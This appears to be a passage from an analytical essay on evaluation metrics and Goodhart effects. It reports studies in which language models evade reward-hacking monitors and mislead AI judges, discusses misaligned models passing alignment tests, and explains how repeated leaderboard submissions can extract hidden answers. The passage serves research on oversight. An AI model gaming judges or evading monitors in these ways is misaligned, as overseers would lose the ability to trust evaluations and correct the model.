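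Another objection is that aligned models may be much rarer, and tests much worse, than in MacDermott's example. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this calculation and adds that several independent detectors might make up for a weak one. He was arguing against the view that developers who detect misalignment can only stop developing AI or train against the detector, and his example does show another option, though sometimes a poor one.

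The most thorough reply is *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post that rejects both the rule that developers should never train on such a test and the opposite rule. It uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test

In MacDermott's example this is 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test pushes the ratio in brackets towards 1, but it can also raise the odds before the test, and the final odds depend only on the product. Even if training makes the test worthless, it beats selection if more than half of the models it produces are aligned.

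The reply describes how this could happen. Developers ask a weak model early in training whether it is aligned, when it may not yet be able to deceive them, and restart training until it says yes. They then continue with a curriculum designed to make progress easy for honest models and difficult for dishonest ones, and keep penalising the wrong answer. By the end, practically every model claims to be aligned, so the question is no longer useful as a test. But more of the models might still be aligned, if values become hard to change once acquired.

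The reply also questions whether the closeness of passing and failing models is enough to predict what training will do. If the rest of the training objective strongly favours misaligned models that fail over misaligned ones that pass, a small penalty for failing may change very little. A bad enough test can also do damage whether it is used for training or for selection. For example, a test that rewards models for confessing few mistakes could be harder for a mostly aligned model that honestly reports its errors than for a misaligned one that never admits any. Discarding the models that fail would then favour the misaligned model.

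If each training run cost $10 billion, a figure the reply uses, 5.6 attempts would cost $56 billion, most of it spent on discarded models. A developer who can afford only one run has to accept whatever model it produces, so the share of aligned models matters more than the quality of the test.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also notes that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, because very few things have exactly zero correlation with it. If one of these proxies resembles the test, training optimizes for the test to some extent even though nobody deliberately included it, which blurs MacDermott's distinction.

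The formula in the reply is correct, and MacDermott's 50% and 10% are special cases of it. But the early-question scenario is hypothetical, and neither post measures how much training on a real test weakens that test or improves the models.

### Training against a monitor in practice

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports some measurements, though of reward hacking rather than misalignment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, medical questions and short biographies, each with a loophole in the reward. During training, a monitor looked for reward hacking. The monitor was either an AI judge that read the output or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

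The straightforward approach was to subtract reward whenever the monitor detected a hack. On the programming problems, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the resulting models solved fewer problems than models trained with the loophole closed.

The monitors' accuracy before training did not predict this. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors from the correct labels by flipping some of them at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and improved performance as well as the real monitors or better, even though the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit. With the 90% monitor, an honest attempt had a higher expected reward than an attempted hack (about 1.25 compared with 0.8).

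MacDermott's example uses a test that is right 90% of the time and easy to evade, and this result separates those two properties. Training against an equally accurate monitor with unpredictable errors worked fairly well, so his example goes wrong because the test is easy to evade. Developers can measure a monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of examples, but they cannot easily measure how evadable it is before they train against it. Four AI judges did about equally well on such a set, yet the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training.

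In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by 30% to 34%. This is evidence against the idea that a metric stays valid as long as nobody trains on it. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges, or judges given better instructions, might have remained accurate.

Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking more but made evasion more likely. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs collapsed and produced almost only wrong answers. The researchers also tried dropping flagged outputs from the training data without penalising them. This resembles MacDermott's selection, except that the model is trained on the remaining outputs before it produces the next batch. Hacking still occurred when a probe screened the outputs, and when judges screened them, the method had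 no advantage over penalties.

Wong and colleagues then designed better interventions for the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or had the probe screen outputs. On the medical questions, where hacking meant agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the hacking rate fell by 22.4 percentage points with a probe and 23.2 with a judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance dropped by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. On the biographies, where the model could gain reward for detail by inventing facts, the improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, while the first version had not reduced it. The probe cut it by only 9 points.

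"Doomed" therefore describes naive training on a detector quite well, but it is too strong as a general claim. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites similar results from lie-detector experiments by FAR, a research organisation. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained against it with reinforcement learning lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time.

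The evidence is limited because Wong and colleagues used one small model and loopholes they could verify, and part of their improvement came from easier training problems rather than the monitor. They also conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance. Larger models might find subtler ways around a monitor. A developer worried about hidden misalignment also has no correct labels to show whether the training worked, so MacDermott wants to keep a good detector for the final check.

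### Choosing the best of many outputs

Developers can also select among the outputs of a single model. In best-of-n, the system produces n answers to the same question, a judge scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters stay the same, but the answers users receive can change substantially, and this change can be described exactly.

Take one possible answer and let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score lower. For this answer to win, the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower, which makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If there are no ties, it comes to

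log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 for two draws, 1.4 for ten and 3.6 for a hundred. Beirami and colleagues proved in 2025 that the divergence never exceeds this value. Wahi (2026) uses this result in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which compares different ways to optimise a language model system.

Selection can make rare exploits common even though the bound grows slowly. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers exploit a flaw in the judge and get the top score. If the judge picks the best of 100 draws, the chance that at least one draw contains the exploit is 1 − 0.99^100, so about 63% of the selected answers will exploit the flaw. The developers may not know about it. If they had checked the judge on 50 ordinary answers beforehand, there is a 60% chance that they would not have seen the exploit.

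Wahi also derives a limit on the harm. If the judge's error always lies within a range of width M, a shift with divergence d can raise the average error by at most M × √(d/2). For two draws, this limit is 0.31 × M. For twenty or more draws, √(d/2) is greater than 1 and the limit is useless, because the average error cannot rise by more than M.

Wahi illustrates the problem with a model that has five possible outputs. It gives a worthless answer (true value 0) 50% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 30% of the time and a good one (0.9) 16% of the time. Two poor answers, worth 0.4 and 0.1, appear 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. One judge overrates the two poor answers, giving them 0.92 and 1.00, and gives the good answer 0.80. Another judge gives the worthless answer 0.90 and the good one 0.85. With Wahi's numbers, best-of-n selection has the following results.

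| Draws | Judge that overrates rare answers: score | True value | Judge that overrates the common answer: score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the first judge, selection helps a great deal up to eight draws, but further draws undo all of the gain while the score keeps rising. With the second judge, a single extra draw removes over 40% of the true value, even though the measured divergence of the outputs is still small. Whether a method moves a system towards the judge's mistakes matters more than how far it moves the system.

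MacDermott's developers avoid the first problem because they stop once a system passes. If the system returned the first answer that the first judge scored at least 0.8, it would need five draws on average, and the answers would have a true value of 0.79, better than best-of-n achieves with any number of draws. Raising the threshold to 1.00 would lower the true value to 0.10. So a developer selecting by a metric with unknown flaws is probably safer with a moderate threshold than with the top score. Buyers who take the first entry on a leaderboard are selecting by the top score. A threshold doesn't fix a judge's errors on common answers, though. With the second judge, the 0.8 threshold gives a true value of 0.22, which is worse than no selection.

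### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares selection with training, which changes a model's weights, and with revising the prompt, the instructions that a system receives with every task. In prompt revision, a person or a program edits the prompt repeatedly and keeps each edit only if it doesn't lower the score. According to Wahi, all three methods can exploit the same errors in a score.

One of Wahi's examples comes from a system for reviewing contracts and compliance documents. A program rewrote the system's prompt, and an AI judge checked, among other things, whether the explanations matched those of human reviewers. One edit raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but only by getting the system to use wording the judge was more likely to pass. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

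*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports these figures for systems that its author helped to run. The ten sets of test cases had 9 to 100 cases each, and the pass rates come from single runs, although repeating a run typically changed the result by no more than one case. The work was not designed as a controlled comparison of prompts with training or selection. It shows that prompt revision can produce a large false gain, but not how often this happens.

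In another case from the same report, the program was supposed to improve the prompt of an AI judge that rated code on a five-point scale. One of its edits replaced all of the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings in the expected form, and the evaluation software silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program chose the edited prompt as the winner. The program only had to try an edit that happened to trigger the fault and keep whatever scored best, which required no insight into the scoring system.

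Developers can read a prompt, compare it with earlier versions and undo an edit, but none of this works as well with a model's billions of parameters. However, even a one-line edit to a prompt can completely change a system's behaviour in ways developers can't foresee. Limiting the length of edits therefore doesn't limit the change in behaviour in the way that limiting the number of draws does when selecting by a metric.

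Training is not always the most dangerous of the three methods, because their ranking depends on the flaws of the particular score. In Wahi's five-output example, a mathematical stand-in for training reached a true value of 0.67 with the first judge, then fell to 0.40 under the strongest pressure Wahi applied, while best-of-n fell to 0.10. A stand-in for prompt revision, with a strict limit on how much it could change, finished at 0.60 with the first judge but fell to 0.04 with the second. These stand-ins are formulas applied to five outputs, and the end points depend on how much pressure Wahi applied to each.

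Developers often combine selection and training. They revise a prompt, sample several answers, let a judge choose one, and later train a new model on the chosen answers. If 1% of the original answers exploited the judge, choosing the best of 100 answers to each prompt could raise that share to 63% in the new training data. The new model would then learn the exploit, even though the developers never used the judge's score as a reward.

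## When a second metric is independent evidence

A component metric can lose validity even if developers never train on it, select by it or adjust for it. Suppose a composite contains two AI judges, one for accuracy and one for helpfulness, and both overrate long answers. A developer who trains on the accuracy judge alone will get longer answers. These will also raise the helpfulness score, making it a less valid measure of helpfulness. This contradicts the first premise of the argument for observing without optimising, which is that a metric loses validity only when developers optimise for it.

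How much a second metric adds therefore depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Two tests instead of one

In MacDermott's example, one model in ten is aligned, and a model that passes a single 90% accurate test has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose the developers add a second test, also right 90% of the time, and keep only models that pass both. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, an aligned model passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a misaligned one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01:

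P(aligned | passes both) = (0.81 × 0.1) / (0.81 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.081 / 0.09 = 90%

But the developers also have to discard more models, since they now need about 11 attempts on average instead of 5.6. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, every model that passes one also passes the other, and the chance stays at 50%.

Most real pairs of tests probably fall somewhere in between. The important number is how many of the misaligned models that fooled the first test also fool the second. (The table assumes that an aligned model's two results are independent.)

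| Share of those models that also fool the second test | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

Each test is 90% accurate in every row, so developers can't find out which row they are in by measuring each test's accuracy separately. They would have to examine the misaligned models that passed the first test, and outside an experiment they don't know which models those are.

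Two tests that make independent mistakes on ordinary models might still fail together on models that have learned to evade one of them. Suppose the developers train on the first test until every model passes it. If the second test is unaffected, a model that passes both still has a 50% chance of being aligned, the same as with one good test. If whatever fools the first test also fools the second, the chance falls to the original 10%.

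### Shared and private errors

The same reasoning applies to judges that give scores. We can write the score that each judge on a panel gives an answer as

score = true quality + shared error + private error

The shared error is the same for every judge on the panel, while the private error belongs to one judge. When J judges average their scores, their private errors partly cancel out. The shared error is in every score, so it is also in the average. If the errors are independent of each other and zero on average, the variance of the panel's error is

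variance of shared error + (variance of private error) / J

Suppose the error shared by all judges and the error specific to each judge both have a variance of 1. A single judge then has a total error variance of 2, the average of a panel of four has 1.25, and the average of a panel of a hundred has 1.01. No panel can get below 1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses this as an effective panel size, which is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. The panel of four has an effective size of 1.6, and the panel of a hundred has an effective size of just under 2.

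The random errors in the simulated monitors of Wong and colleagues, which a model could not learn to exploit, were private in this sense.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, because an error they all share doesn't make their scores differ. If we measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the J judges' scores and the panel's mean, its expected value is (J − 1)/J times the variance of the private error, and the shared error drops out. Suppose four judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and all four judges may have overrated it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

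Researchers therefore need outside information about quality. They usually get it from a gold judge, and estimate each panel member's error by subtracting the gold judge's score from that member's score. Any mistake by the gold judge then appears in all of these differences and looks just like an error the panel members share.

Two gold judges with independent errors would solve this problem, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate judges from different model families. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. So on the prompts without an answer key, where researchers most need a gold judge, the two tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

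The shared error also limits how much a panel can reduce the overestimate that comes from picking the highest-scoring answer. If a panel picks the best of K answers and its errors are normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2 × v × log K) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's error. This leaves out any constant error that applies to all answers to a prompt, since that can't change which answer wins. With 32 answers and the variances above, the limit is 3.7 for one judge, 2.9 for four and 2.6 for an unlimited number, so adding judges lowers the limit by less than a third.

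### When the gold judge is fooled too

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens to one metric when a language model is optimised against another. The experiment used reward models, which are language models trained to score answers the way a person would. One with 6 billion parameters served as the gold judge. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train and check smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and tracked its scores from both that reward model and the gold judge.

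The small reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Under best-of-n, it followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected and the original outputs, and a and b depend on the small reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 when they trained directly on preferences without a reward model.

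The gold score, which was not being optimized, exposed the gaming here when it fell. But Gao and colleagues had defined the gold score as the truth, so their experiment could not reveal a case in which the gold judge was also wrong.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found such a case. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score without any reasoning. Models trained against those judges got nearly the highest possible score from them while their gold scores fell, much as in 2022.

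Other small judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When the researchers trained models on these judges, the gold scores kept rising. They then read more than 100 answers from one of the models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently avoided the task and filled its answers with material that misled the judge. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn about this behaviour, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

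The model also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 judges answers in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. On creative writing, it preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed this small model above several much more capable ones.

GPT-4.1's verdicts became invalid even though no model was trained directly against them, so a metric can fail without direct pressure. Imitation of the gold judge seems to explain part of the failure. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, models trained on these judges no longer fooled the gold judge. But nobody had trained a judge to imitate GPT-4.1, so at least some of the weakness is probably common to many AI judges. The effect was weaker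 with two other base models, and it may depend on which tricks a model happens to learn.

Checking the judges in advance on ordinary answers would have given little warning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the smaller judge trained with the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.9, and the one trained without that reasoning scored 85.1.

### Panels under pressure

A panel of judges is the obvious defence, since a model has to fool several at once. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that panels reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. They trained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on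 ordinary answers but disagreed on optimised ones, especially if they came from different original models.

The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. The larger model rated the chosen summaries better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a panel of five built on the same original model, and 90% with a panel built on five different ones. So diversity among the reward models helped, and it helped more when they differed from the start of training.

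But when the researchers trained language models on the panels, they found five kinds of reward hacking that every reward model in the panel rewarded. About half of a trained assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers so far from the reward models' training examples that the models all make the same errors.

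They also found that the amount of reward hacking they detected depended on the checker. The larger reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the panels, detected less than PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on those data.

Afrin and Shihab measured the overlap and found in one test that a panel of four judges had an effective size of only about 1.5. The real figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another AI judge, whose own noise would look like shared error. Still, they cite a 2026 study by Kohli with a similar result, in which nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

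In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers that a very small model had given to each mathematics problem. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but the panel picked a correct one for only 10%, which was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge. Afrin and Shihab tried more elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest one or weighting the judges by how their errors correlate, but none clearly chose better answers than the plain average.

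This test involved only selection, whereas Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model, Qwen3-4B, on a panel's score. The model learned to solve problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, without access to the correct answers. Its reward was the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a copy of itself as the only judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

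The researchers then replaced the single judge with a panel of four models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The panel should have been fairly hard to fool, because the reward averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The model still found solutions that most of the judges accepted.

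Revealing some of the correct answers to the judge worked much better. When it saw the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1% it declined slightly. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that shared errors can't be detected without outside information, and it suggests that a little reliable information can prevent most of the decline in accuracy. But the model was small, and the problems had definite answers, which developers don't have when they want to score advice or essays.

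### Texas schools and a test nobody prepared for

Education researchers have had the same problem for much longer. In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school. The scores also affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

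*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no consequences for students or schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the group of students. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country.

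Some of the improvement was real, since Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP in fourth-grade mathematics over four years, clearly more than the country as a whole. Its gains on the state test were much larger. The gap between black and white students also shrank on the state test while growing slightly on NAEP, until it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP.

NAEP could expose the inflated gains partly because schools had no reason to prepare for it, since it didn't report results for individual students or schools. Preparation for the state test also had to leave NAEP scores largely unchanged. Texas published its questions every year, and the next year's looked much the same, so students could raise their scores by practising that style. NAEP followed a national framework, used several question formats, and covered more material by giving each student only a sample of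 a larger pool of questions. Skills specific to the state test were therefore of little use on NAEP, while better reading or mathematics should have raised both scores. Trained administrators gave NAEP, whereas teachers gave the state test to their own students.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 students at 20 Texas schools. The school averages on these tests correlated strongly with each other (0.71 to 0.88). The reading and mathematics averages on the state test correlated at 0.85, so anyone who looked only at those two scores would have found them reassuringly consistent. But the correlations between the state test and the other tests were close to zero (−0.07 to 0.21).

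The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. They also did not establish why the state test and NAEP diverged, although they considered narrow test preparation a plausible cause. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* pointed to an apparent conflict with another RAND study, which had praised the state's gains on NAEP. The dispute was about how impressive those gains were, and even on a favourable reading, the gains on the state test were several times larger.

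### Testing whether metrics fail together

NAEP was a separate test, whereas unused questions from the state test would have shared that test's format and probably its score inflation. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) recommends more generally that developers hold out whole metrics as well as individual examples. Fresh examples show whether a system has learned to do well on a metric, while a fresh metric can show whether the system meets requirements that the training metrics left out.

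In their theory, each metric represents one requirement with a minimum standard, and developers draw metrics at random from a large population of requirements. A system pays a penalty between 0 and 1 for each standard it misses. The developers want to know how much larger the average penalty is across the whole population than on the metrics used in training. To estimate this difference to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to draw

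8 × log(4/δ) / ε²

fresh metrics. For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 3,500 metrics with ten examples each. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis has nine components.

Fewer metrics may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case for a simple method. The assumption of random draws is harder to satisfy, because developers tend to choose the metrics that are easiest to build, often with the same few AI models as judges. A new metric may well repeat the mistakes of the old ones. The guarantee also requires developers to finish the system before they draw the fresh metrics. If they revise the system in response to the results, they need to draw new metrics.

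A more direct approach is to train a model against one metric and measure how much worse the others become. One proposed experiment would do this with several methods of detecting misalignment on AuditingBench, a benchmark for such methods. After training a model against one method, the researchers would measure how much less the model misbehaves and, in the cases where it still does, how much worse the other methods have become at detecting it. The second measurement covers only those cases because a fall in detections could otherwise mean that the model had improved.

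Nobody seems to have published the full experiment, although Liu and colleagues came close. They tracked scores instead of detection rates, and found that the damage extended to GPT-4.1 when the training judge had imitated another model's reasoning. But they compared AI judges only with other AI judges, which could share blind spots for many reasons. A stronger test would include a method that works differently, such as a probe of the model's internal activations or a check against known answers.

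## Hidden test questions with published scores

Texas schools got no NAEP results of their own, but on most AI benchmarks with private questions, developers see their own scores, often many times. This is the most common way to let developers observe a metric without training on it, though it is better at keeping the questions secret than at preventing developers from gaming the score.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

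Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a developer can submit a list of guesses as often as they like and see the percentage correct each time. They submit one list, change one answer, and resubmit. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, they can learn every answer in about 4,000 submissions without solving any of the problems.

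*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster attack. The developer submits many lists of random guesses, about half of which score slightly above 50% by luck. The developer keeps those lists and answers each question the way most of them do. A kept list is right on only about 50.6% of the 4,000 questions, but if the developer submits 1,000 lists, the combined answers should be right on about 61%. They would still get only 50% on any other questions.

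Blum and Hardt tried this on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The setup imitated Kaggle, a machine learning contest platform that publishes scores on one part of a test during a contest and uses the other part for the final ranking. The attack strongly inflated the public score, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. In general, the inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers, so four times as many submissions double it.

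Few developers would do this on purpose. But a developer who tries a hundred small changes in good faith and keeps those that raised the score does something similar, because some of those changes improved the model and others just happened to suit these questions. Looking at a metric once puts no pressure on it, but using the result to decide what to do next does.

A composite can make this worse if its operator publishes every component score. Artificial Analysis does, so each entry gives the developer nine numbers to react to instead of one.

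Hidden answers also leak through carelessness. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Kaggle, describe several cases from the platform in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. In a contest on radio telescope signals, the organisers processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could use the timestamps to predict the labels. In an earthquake prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data.

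### The best of several entries

A published score can be too high even if the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good models, whose scores differ only by independent random errors, and reports only the best result. If the errors are normally distributed, the best score will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the ten.

How much this matters depends on the length of the test. The table assumes that every entry has a true accuracy of 50%.

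| Entries | Best entry above the mean, in standard deviations | On 100 questions | On 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |

This is the regressional Goodhart effect again. Retesting the winner on the same questions would not help much, but using fresh questions removes the effect because the luck does not carry over to them.

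Real entries rarely fit the assumptions exactly. If they differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. On a fixed set of questions, similar models also tend to fail on the same ones, so their scores share much of the same luck, and picking the highest scorer gains less from it. Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 entries in a Kaggle contest on photo quality misjudged roughly the same photos.

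### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism limits leakage by telling developers less about their scores. The organiser sets a margin and keeps track of the best score so far. When a new entry beats that score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, so the developer doesn't learn how far the entry fell short.

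With a margin of 1 point, five entries might go like this:

| Entry | Actual score | Score the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 60 |
| 3 | 59.2 | 60 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 61 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 61 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, so the published score can rise only about a hundred times, however many entries the developer makes. The developer learns only that the other entries set no new record. This makes the random-list attack ineffective. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight would beat all the earlier ones even if no margin were required, so the attacker has a handful of useful lists to combine instead of about 500.

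The guarantee concerns the best score on the leaderboard. For a suitable margin, the published best score is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of

(log(k × n) / n)^(1/3)

of the true score of the best entry so far, even if the developer chooses every entry in response to the earlier results. With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions raises this bound by about 13%, whereas the possible inflation under Kaggle's method grows tenfold.

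The bound is loose, though. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 answers, the formula gives 16 percentage points before the constant factor. The mechanism did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiment, where the inflation was no more than the luckiest random list would show by chance (about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists). They used a version that sets its own margin with a significance test, which they describe as mostly a heuristic.

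Blum and Hardt also prove that, for k entries scored on n hidden questions, no method of reporting scores can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if the developer fixes all the entries in advance. When k entries are equally good, the amount by which luck raises the best score grows at the same rate. So the Ladder can stop developers from learning the answers, but no reporting rule can remove the advantage of many tries.

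Developers can also get around the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Some participants do use several accounts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organisers of a dental scan contest, who counted only each team's latest entry. The organisers later noticed accounts with identical scores on many test cases, which would be very unlikely if the models had been trained independently, and removed the duplicates.

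### Tests that survived reuse

Some of the most heavily reused tests in machine learning have held up better than this theory predicts. Thousands of papers have reported results on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, yet when Recht and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet models on new images, the models ranked in almost the same order. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found something similar on Kaggle, where public leaderboards predicted the order on the private test data remarkably well. Sculley and colleagues, who summarise both studies, write that the results deeply surprised them.

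Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. If developers use the hidden test only to check whether their latest model is well above their previous best, and ignore small differences, they are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Their own data from the photo contest fit this picture. The 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions, and the leading entries did slightly worse on the public part of the test than on the private part, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the leaderboard with the Ladder, only a few places among the top ten changed. (The teams had chosen their entries in response to Kaggle's ordinary scores, so this doesn't show how they would have behaved under the Ladder.)

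Because the order of the models is stable, people who used these benchmarks to pick the better of two models were mostly right. But every score could still be too high by a similar amount.

Language models may fare worse than ImageNet models, which learned from a fixed set of images that developers could keep free of test images. Language models learn from huge collections of web text that may contain the test questions, close variants of them or discussions of the answers. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tried contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets.

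The purpose of testing has also changed. A good ImageNet score was supposed to predict performance on more images of the same kind, so new images of that kind are a fair test. People expect a language model to handle problems unlike those it was trained on, which fresh questions in a familiar format don't test.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K. The accuracy of some models in the Phi and Mistral families was up to 13% lower on the new problems. GSM8K is public, so this result shows that exposure to the questions can inflate scores. It doesn't show that repeated scores on a hidden test would have the same effect.

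### Ten thousand scores on a hundred tasks

The organisers of ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, acknowledge that scores can leak information about hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks since the set was created in 2019, and that the organisers had returned about 10,000 scores on them. Each score could reveal a tiny amount about the tasks, and the paper describes the combined effect as a significant risk of overfitting. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adds that participants could infer traits of the tasks, deliberately or not, from how their scores changed as they revised their entries.

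That makes 100 scores for every hidden task, compared with about one score for every two photos on the public part of the Kaggle test. But the answer to an ARC task is a whole grid of coloured squares, so random guesses almost always fail and the attack with random lists wouldn't work. The organisers describe a risk but don't estimate how much it inflated anyone's score.

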